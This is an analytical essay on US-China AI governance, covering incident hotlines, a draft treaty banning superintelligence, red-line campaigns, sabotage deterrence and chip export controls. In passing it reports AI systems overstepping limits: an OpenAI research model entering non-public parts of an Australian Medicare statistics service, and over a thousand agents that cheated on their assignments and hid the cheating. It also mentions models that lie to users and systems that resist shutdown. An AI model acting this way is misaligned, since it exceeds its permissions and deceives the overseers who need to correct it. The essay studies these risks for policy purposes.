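The September agreement to set up an incident channel left almost all of the channel's design undecided. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. The channel would not limit either country's AI, and it has no means of enforcement or verification.

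The usual precedents come from the Cold War. Before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, Soviet diplomats in Washington relied on a telegraph runner to carry urgent messages, according to an article in Lawfare. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notices around the clock about arms control agreements. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees merit in the centers' short, formatted messages. Officials must decide what they need to tell each other before they can design the form.

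Karson and Koh would limit notices to discrete events in which an AI system endangers life or property and "an urgent large-scale response" is required. These include malfunctions, theft of models and misuse by criminals, but not problems that build up slowly or attacks that one government attributes to the other. Xiao would add unexpected behaviour by frontier models and newly discovered vulnerabilities, which could justify a warning before anyone is harmed. The Center for American Progress, which calls its version an "AI red phone", wants the two governments to define what counts as a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI.

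In one arrangement that Karson and Koh suggest, the State Department and CAISI would staff the American end of the line, and the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration would staff the Chinese end. The diplomats would maintain the line, and the technical staff would understand the messages. The State Department already hosts the American nuclear center. Xiao would start more simply, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

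Al-Sayed identifies a problem that none of these arrangements solves. A government knows when it moves its own missiles, but when an AI model does something dangerous, the company usually knows first, and American companies share information with the government largely by choice. Some recent hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported them. She therefore thinks a channel would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies. That may be too strong, since a voluntary report is still worth passing on, but the channel's speed would depend on how quickly companies reported incidents. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, could recommend a remedy. It has 120 days to report on federal AI policy, and its subjects reportedly include AI incident reporting (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence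 Force should build a last-resort defense*).

Jiang's proposed military hotline would let a government explain that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Karson and Koh want a standard template for technical facts, with accusations and intelligence left to other channels. Kyle Chan of Brookings favours "selective sharing", in which officials start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, instead of first negotiating everything they must disclose.

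At a minimum, officials who receive a notice of an AI incident would need to confirm receipt, warn whoever runs the affected systems and tell the people who might otherwise order retaliation. A review afterwards would also help. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren list such a review among the four functions of a standing dialogue, alongside common definitions, routine exchanges and procedures for notices.

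Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. If one government embarrasses the other over a mistaken warning, the embarrassed officials will wait until they are certain before sending another, and by then the warning may be useless. Jiang's "still under investigation" category helps because the sender can correct the warning later.

A false reassurance would be more dangerous. A government that had ordered an attack might report it as an accident, and the channel would give the receiver no way to check, so officials would have to compare the notice with what they could see on their own networks. Silence would also be hard to interpret in a voluntary system, because it could mean that nothing had happened, that the company had told nobody, or that the government had chosen not to report the incident.

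### The Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service that publishes figures on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running an internal training and evaluation exercise at the time and informed Services Australia, the agency responsible, twelve weeks later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September.

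The damage seems to have been small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the files as aggregated statistics and the impact as "relatively minor", though he called the late notice unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company later apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages to show that there were delays in Canberra as well as at OpenAI.

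Suppose the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's statistics service instead. Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American company with close ties to US security agencies. They would not have known that it came from a training exercise or, at first, that it had reached only statistics. Washington could have prevented a serious misunderstanding with a short message saying that the access was unintended and the company was investigating.

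Under Karson and Koh's definition, American officials would probably not have sent one, because the incident neither endangered life nor called for an urgent large-scale response. Xiao's wording would cover it as unexpected behaviour by a frontier model. The case suggests a threshold based only on harm is too high. Officials should also ask whether the other government is likely to mistake the event for an attack. But neither threshold would have helped during those twelve weeks unless OpenAI had told the American government what had happened.

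The incident also shows that a channel about frontier AI could help ordinary public services, for example by warning a health agency that someone else's model had entered its systems.

### Missing thresholds and unanswered calls

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accepts the Cold War contacts as an example of crisis communication. But he argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one, both of which he considers essential. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, he concludes that one government could still misread a technical event as an attack.

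Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a good domestic system for collecting reports of AI incidents. But they argue that governments should not wait for those systems, because negotiating a channel takes time and AI risks are growing quickly. Godek and Elmgren would use the same dialogue to write the definitions and set up the notices. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea. Chan expects the two sides to develop the details as they share their first cases.

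These replies are convincing if the first cases are mild. Officials could practise on incidents that are over and largely public, and the Medicare case would suit them well because neither country was the victim. If the first notice arrived during a crisis, LaRoche's objection would apply in full.

The history of other US-China hotlines is another reason for doubt. Chinese officials did not answer American calls after US bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Karson and Koh report that China also left the Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two militaries, unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the "balloon incident" of 2023. Even when that line works, it requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

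Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silence to how Chinese officials make decisions. AsiaOne quotes her as saying that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Low-ranking officers have little power to act sooner.

Karson and Koh hope to avoid this by keeping the AI channel out of military hands and using it for routine exchanges, so that a message would not seem unusual. They also think the Cyberspace Administration could pass notices to technical staff without first sending them up the political chain. This would help China receive a notice, but it might not produce a reply, because civilian officials there answer to the same leaders as military ones.

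The channel should therefore be useful even when nobody replies. In Belgrade the United States had something to explain, but nobody answered its telephone call. A written notice could have delivered the explanation anyway. Such a notice works without a reply only when a government is reporting a problem with its own systems. A government that wanted the other to explain a suspicious intrusion would still need an answer, and Freeman's "days if not longer" is much too slow for an exchange between automated cyber systems.

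### Children, jobs and education

Xiao thinks systemic risks may be the least politically sensitive of her three categories, and so the easiest place for the governments to show goodwill. Both have expressed growing concern about protecting children from AI's harms. She also names employment, retraining and education. Sun's list of topics also includes public health, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. These subjects would bring everyday AI into the dialogue even if its security agenda stayed narrow.

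Talks about everyday AI might cause less friction because officials can compare studies of how chatbots affect teenagers without discussing nuclear command systems or the weights of a frontier model. Cai's warning against treating civilian AI as a security question need not prevent these talks, provided that education officials hold them and security agencies stay out.

The main argument for narrow cooperation, that some dangers cross borders, is much weaker for AI in schools and workplaces. A pathogen made with an AI model's help could spread from one country to the other, while a bad tutoring program in Ohio does not endanger pupils in Sichuan. Each government can regulate its own schools and employers without the other's consent. Talks would help each government learn which safeguards or retraining schemes had worked before it wrote its own rules. That fits the "parallel" approach, although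 MacCarthy and Schonander's short list of technical risks leaves these subjects out. Such talks would also require education and labour officials, who have little reason to attend a dialogue about hacking and biological weapons.

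## The case for a treaty that limits the most powerful systems

Narrow cooperation would leave companies free to build whatever they can. A laboratory in San Francisco or Beijing could keep working towards superintelligence even if officials in both capitals answered every message on the incident channel. Supporters of a treaty want the two governments to agree on a point where that work must stop.

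Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the case for a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably be a catastrophe. They explain that an automated process, rather than a developer writing line by line, shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can then directly set its goals. Current models sometimes lie to users or cheat at their tasks against their developers' wishes. If the same methods produced a system far more capable than people, its makers might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Such a system would threaten both China and the United States, whichever country's company had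 built it, so neither would gain by building it first.

If only one country stopped, the danger would remain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, its closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. Each government therefore has good reason to stop only if the other does.

### What the draft treaty would ban

The draft has fifteen articles. Article I forbids each party from developing superintelligence or permitting work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the working rules use quantities that inspectors can measure. The unit for chips is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

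| Limit | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Bans larger training runs |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Bans larger runs that modify an existing model |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Requires a report and approval before a larger run starts |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 in 2025 | Requires the owner to keep the chips in a monitored facility |

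These limits are low. California's vetoed bill covered models starting at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban training outright. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the front of the field in August 2025, took about 3×10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. They point out that earlier arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

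Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the treaty by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. A technical body does the daily work, subject to either country's veto. Article IV sets the rules for medium-sized training runs (10^22 to 10^24 FLOP). A developer must disclose its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An American company would therefore need a Chinese official's approval for these runs, even though they are smaller than the one that trained DeepSeek-V3.

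Articles V to VII deal with chips. Each country has 120 days to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities, and must update its register at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. The technical body tracks new chips from the factory onwards, and the Council may cap annual production. Inspectors monitor what the chips are doing, and if they cannot tell, the operator must turn the chips off. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s is exempt from these rules because it would need about two years to reach the Strict Threshold.

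Articles VIII and IX restrict research, which is the most unusual part of the draft. They cover work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across unmonitored sites, or produce more efficient AI chips. The technical body would class each activity as either "controlled", meaning monitored, or "prohibited". The ban on prohibited work would also cover funding, teaching and publishing it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they include it because better methods would otherwise let developers reach the same dangerous abilities with less computing.

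### Enforcement and exit

A party that suspects cheating can ask for a short-notice "challenge inspection" under Article X. The suspected country must open the site within 24 hours and can face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the Council has to approve each one by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites. The same rule appears to apply when the Council decides under Article XI whether a party has broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers, offering them asylum and relying on each country's own intelligence services.

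The main penalty is in Article XII, which lets any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence take "Protective Actions". Outside emergencies, it should first try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The other parties promise not to retaliate, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep that promise after a strike on its own territory.

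Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the thresholds need changing, and Article XIV provides for amendments and a review conference every three years. A country can leave under Article XV on 12 months' notice, but it must give up or disable its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues admit that such terms are difficult to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. The terms would be even harder to enforce against either of the two countries that run the Council.

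MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. Its *Summary* describes a path that begins with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs come next, and limits on training only after that. The planned incident channel fits the second stage. A supporter of the treaty can therefore back most of what advocates of narrow cooperation want as a first step.

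### Red lines, prohibitions and who signed them

Three sets of shorter texts ask for limits without drafting a treaty. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. It endorses no particular list, but its examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, releasing systems that can copy themselves without permission, and building systems that people cannot shut down. With less than a month until the deadline, the United States and China have jointly accepted only one of these limits, the one on nuclear launch authority, in their Lima statement.

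The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, makes a simpler proposal. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015. The first signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

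The third set comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, started it with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In its Beijing statement of March 2024, the group proposed red lines, including one on AI that replicates itself without human oversight. In Venice that September, it agreed on the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which asked states to support emergency preparedness, independent audits and research on verification. The London meeting in 2026 again addressed the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

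Yao and Zhang also signed the red lines call and, as Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports, the Statement on Superintelligence. Adding up signatures across the three efforts therefore overstates how many leading Chinese scientists support limits. Support from the Chinese company Z.ai is more surprising, because it builds advanced models. The company signed the red lines call, and its chief executive signed the Statement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found fifteen staff signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from those companies' leaders. Some senior staff at American companies signed the red lines call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

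None of these people can commit a government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official Chinese statements, including one that mankind should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That falls short of accepting a limit on training, let alone American inspectors in Chinese data centres.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect restraint to come from fear of attack instead of a treaty. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States can already use cyberattacks and other means to disable a rival's AI project, and they have a motive if the project might escape control or give the rival decisive power. If each government expects the other to sabotage such a project, neither has much to gain from starting one.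 Hendrycks and his coauthors say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist, not advocating attacks, and they suggest ways to keep it stable.

MAIM is attractive because nobody has to negotiate it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats deterrence as promising, because it would slow both sides down, but raises serious objections. Sabotage could lead to war. If developers protected their projects well enough against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. Sabotage would also be more likely to delay AI progress than to end it.

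Without agreed limits, it is also hard to know what would provoke an attack, because each government has to guess which of the other's data centres are dangerous and which merely run many chatbots. The draft treaty sets a limit measured in FLOP and a procedure for asking questions before any attack. It still depends on much the same threat, though, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that deterrence is "core to the effectiveness" of their agreement. Hendrycks signed the red lines call, so he evidently sees room for both deterrence and agreed limits.

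### Support in 2026

The best-known political proposal of 2026 was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, says the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using export controls for the same purpose.

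Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI as well as superintelligence. On the day the bill was announced, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The ban might therefore apply to a product already on sale, and a treaty modelled on it would have to deal with both existing and future systems.

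Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, and was unsure how much support the bill would attract. Forkast reported in September that it had no cosponsors. Sanders had already brought the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi to Capitol Hill in April for a public meeting on existential risk (Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, 2026). In Canada, members of several parties have backed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI that asks their government to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban.

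Guerreschi, who campaigns for a treaty led by Trump and Xi, cites polling in which 77% of American voters supported a strong international AI treaty. Those voters may still object to a treaty that stops their AI tools from improving. Neither president has endorsed such a treaty, and in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a new version of the draft in July and repeated that the political will for it did not yet exist.

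### Do both governments see the same danger?

The claim that neither country gains by building superintelligence first is true only if the builder would lose control of it. When answering the charge that their treaty would help authoritarian governments, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give them unrivalled military and economic power. A president who thinks his engineers can keep control will see the treaty as giving up that power, and one who suspects that his rival thinks this about his own engineers will be afraid to stop.

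Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at or attended leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is already far higher than the risk any government accepts from nuclear power. This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts the figure, but it does little to persuade a government that thinks the true figure is close to zero, or one that would rather rely on AI systems to help solve the control problem. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be capable or trustworthy enough for that work.

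Recent accidents have somewhat strengthened the case for the treaty. According to Axios, the Hugging Face escape involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents that were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. The incident shows that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its agents. It is much weaker evidence for the premise of the treaty's preamble, that a future system could overpower every government.

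### Thresholds that age

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now could produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7×10^25 FLOP today. By the end of 2026, a run at the draft's Strict Threshold could already produce a model that would have taken more than 4×10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1.

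The technical body could respond by lowering the limits. Its director-general may do so immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either country could let it expire. Lower limits would also apply to more people. To keep pace with a threefold annual gain, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single H100 within three years. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a year or so later inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

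This is their main reason for restricting research, because the thresholds can stay where they are if methods stop improving. But progress can come suddenly. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. A few researchers with ordinary hardware might find another such method. By the proposal's count, the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but some 70,000 people attend the top conferences.

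The draft also assumes that existing models cannot do much AI research. That judgement dates from August 2025, and Brockman's description of Astra suggests it is no longer a safe assumption. If models already in use can invent better training methods, governments would have to control what those models do as well as how developers train new ones. Scher and colleagues say that would require more invasive measures, which is why they wanted governments to stop earlier.

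### Third countries and released models

A treaty between the United States and China alone would not last long. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose to deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out and to let members use chips under supervision. This could work for a while because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the terms, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

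Other countries would have little say in return. The Council's members can agree among themselves to amend the treaty, and the amendment then takes effect for everyone. Many governments also have other priorities for AI talks. In consultations before a UN meeting in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. It would be hard to persuade those governments to accept a two-country council that decides who may own chips.

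No government can recall open-weight models that are already public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were freely available. The draft lets people keep using them and tries only to stop large modifications, by limiting post-training to 10^23 FLOP. But by the paper's figures, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, so they would reach 10^23 in about 73 days. A determined group could therefore break the limit with a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor. The longer the negotiations take, the more capable the public models available to such a group will be.

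### Everyday AI under a ban

Most of these texts deliberately leave everyday AI alone. The draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the treaty took effect. It encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, and allows the technical body to exempt areas such as self-driving cars and medical technology even from the Strict Threshold. Scher and colleagues allow these uses mainly because they want people to keep the benefits of AI that is far from superintelligence, and because they think supervised access to chips will persuade countries to join. They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say it should not cover obviously safe software such as spellcheckers.

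The red lines call is the partial exception. Its examples include a ban on AI that deceives people into thinking they are talking to a human, which would apply to an ordinary customer-service chatbot. It would also require developers to assess the effects on children's rights before releasing AI meant for children, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. That rule would apply to an AI tutor in a primary school, however small its model.

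The draft treaty has no such rule. The retail chain in the earlier example could keep ranking job applicants with the same model, and the woman returning from parental leave would still get no interview. The developer could correct the fault by retraining the model within the post-training limit, but the treaty would not require it to. The treaty would, however, limit the supply of better general-purpose models, so shops, schools and benefits offices would have to work for years, possibly decades, with roughly the models they had when it took effect.

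## The case for competing without international limits

A shared limit on AI would require the United States to stop while it is ahead. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules, but according to EconoTimes he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His position allows for American rules and talks with Beijing, but not for limits that other governments help write.

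### The American argument

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, AsiaOne reported. The argument is that whoever has the strongest model can use it to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers have a model good enough to find them. This defence doesn't require inspectors or another country's agreement. A government that is ahead can also negotiate, since it loses little if the talks fail.

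Global rules would also hurt the leader most. If two countries agree on a ceiling for what models may do, the company closest to the ceiling has to stop first. Its rival can keep working until it reaches the same point, so the leader loses its lead.

The last part of the argument is that Beijing would not keep its word. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) assesses the Beijing summit for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Harding concludes that the two countries are still strategic competitors and will probably not strike any "grand bargains". He finds it ironic that China asks both sides to honour their word while it steals intellectual property and smugglers bring American chips across its borders. He also expects China to keep hacking American infrastructure. He wants the administration to presume against Chinese investment proposals, including those in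 AI, unless it can rule out or fully manage the security risk.

Chip smuggling doesn't bear on whether China would keep an AI agreement, because smugglers break American law, not a promise Beijing made. State hacking is a better reason for doubt, because a government that hacks in secret might also secretly train a forbidden model. Harding hardly discusses the AI talks, and he expects future meetings to manage tensions, test commitments and limit risks. An incident channel would suit those aims, so his paper supports refusing a treaty more than refusing to talk.

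### The Chinese argument

The Chinese government publicly supports international rules for AI, so the Chinese case against shared limits appears more in its industrial policy and its complaints about American controls than in its diplomacy.

People in Beijing who call those controls containment can quote the American rules. The one issued in January 2026 cites the need to maintain "technological superiority", and the one issued in November is meant to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. When the same government proposes safety talks, a Chinese official has reason to question their purpose. American experts might use them to learn what Chinese laboratories can do, or to win China's consent to a limit that keeps it behind, such as a freeze on the number of AI chips. Americans who fear losing a lead and Chinese who fear being stuck in second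 place may both be right, because a ceiling on ability would hurt the leader more and a freeze on computing would hurt the follower more.

Beijing also has reason to view Bessent's plan to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists differently than Washington does. Anyone can download China's best-known models, so an agreement against the spread of models could hurt Chinese companies far more than American companies that sell access to closed systems.

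Many conclude that China should first stop depending on American technology. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. Beijing seems willing to go without some American chips to reduce this exposure. In May, according to Harding, Nvidia was still seeking Chinese approval to sell its H200 chip, months after Washington had agreed to consider licences for it. By November Bessent saw a "paucity of orders" and thought Chinese companies were trying to build their own chip industry instead.

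### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Sellers need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau reviews some applications case by case and applies a "presumption of denial" to others, refusing them unless there is a strong reason not to.

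The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, allows case-by-case review for chips below two limits. Their "total processing performance", a rating of how much calculation a chip can do, must be below 21,000, and they must read their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Faster chips still face a presumption of denial. Bessent confirmed in November that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence.

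The seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for chips and that sales of the product to China will not exceed half of its sales in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. Because of the 50% cap, China cannot catch up with the United States in H200s, however many Nvidia makes.

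Because these rules covered where a chip was and not who was using it, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The bureau had decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), announced on 16 November, closes much of this gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a large amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold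 as 12 million TPP, added up across linked data centres. That is about 570 chips at the January ceiling. The bureau is therefore aiming only at fairly large users, whereas the draft treaty would have inspectors watch any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after buying its chips needs a licence too. Those that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule also covers five countries from which the bureau thinks chips are likely to leak. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through one of them, Malaysia.

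| Transaction | Treatment since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class chip from the United States to a buyer in China | Licence; case-by-case review if the seller meets the January conditions |
| More powerful chip to a buyer in China | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Advanced chip to a Chinese-owned company outside China | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips for a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese-owned company | Licence; case-by-case review |
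| Chips for the same data centre, if the computing runs commercial recommender systems | No licence under the remote-access rule |
| Advanced chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the buyer or its parent has its headquarters in the United States |

On paper, then, a Chinese company has a better chance of renting advanced chips in Brazil than of owning them there. The November rule also formally scraps the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau never enforced. That rule, from the last days of the Biden administration, would have created a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and the weights of some models.

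### Copying a model's answers

Chip controls cannot stop distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the research, and only text has to cross the border.

This became a dispute between the governments after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close enough to the American frontier to shock Silicon Valley. Xiao writes that people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled leading American models, and that Bessent then floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao takes no position on whether the copying happened. The small gap between the two countries' models does not prove copying,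 since good engineering would also produce one.

If Chinese developers rely on distillation, they will find it hard to overtake the models they copy, which should reassure Washington. But an American company would lose part of its lead whenever it put a new model on sale. Releasing less would protect that lead but reduce the revenue that pays for the next model.

### How far behind China is

The United States has a small lead over China in AI models and a large one in computing power. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses a common performance index to find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The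 gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private, so the true American lead could be longer.

The gap is about twice as wide in hacking, the subject of Bessent's argument. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

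The difference is much larger in computing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. They cite Huawei's Horinger data centre, one of the largest in China, as an example of the imbalance. The percentages count chips by location, so China's share excludes any computing power that Chinese companies rented in places such as Malaysia.

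China is only three months behind the United States with a seventh of the chips. This is probably partly because a company needs just one successful training run to make a strong model, and because rented chips, better methods and perhaps distillation make that run cheaper. Running the model for millions of customers or thousands of AI agents at the same time takes far more chips. If so, the controls do more to limit how much AI China can run than how good its best model is. That limit would still matter a great deal in a war or in the race to automate research.

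### Do the controls buy time for safety?

Supporters say a lead gives American developers time to make their models safe before competition forces them to hurry. By Raschka's measure, the lead is about three months for models sold to the public, half the six months that Scher and colleagues thought China would need to catch up if the United States paused.

We can't tell how much of the gap the controls have caused, because nobody knows how close Chinese models would be without them. Raschka's launch figures don't show the gap widening. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. But three releases are too few to establish a trend, and the rule on rented computing is less than a month old. If Chinese companies depended heavily on rented chips, the rule's effect should appear in the models they release next year.

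Even a longer lead would not be enough by itself, because the controls do not require American companies to spend the extra months on safety. A company with a rival three months behind has a strong reason to spend them on its next model instead. The argument works only if the US government requires safety work or companies do it voluntarily. Opponents of global rules would then have to accept fairly demanding national ones.

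Bessent's claim about defence has better support, but only for some users. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that Firefox's developers had made but that had not yet reached users. A stronger American model could help those developers find a fault earlier. Once they write the fix, however, a weaker model can use it to find the fault too, which leaves everyone who has not yet updated exposed. The American lead may therefore protect a large bank with the newest models and a quick security team, but not a small hospital that installs updates late.

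### Do they destroy the trust that talks need?

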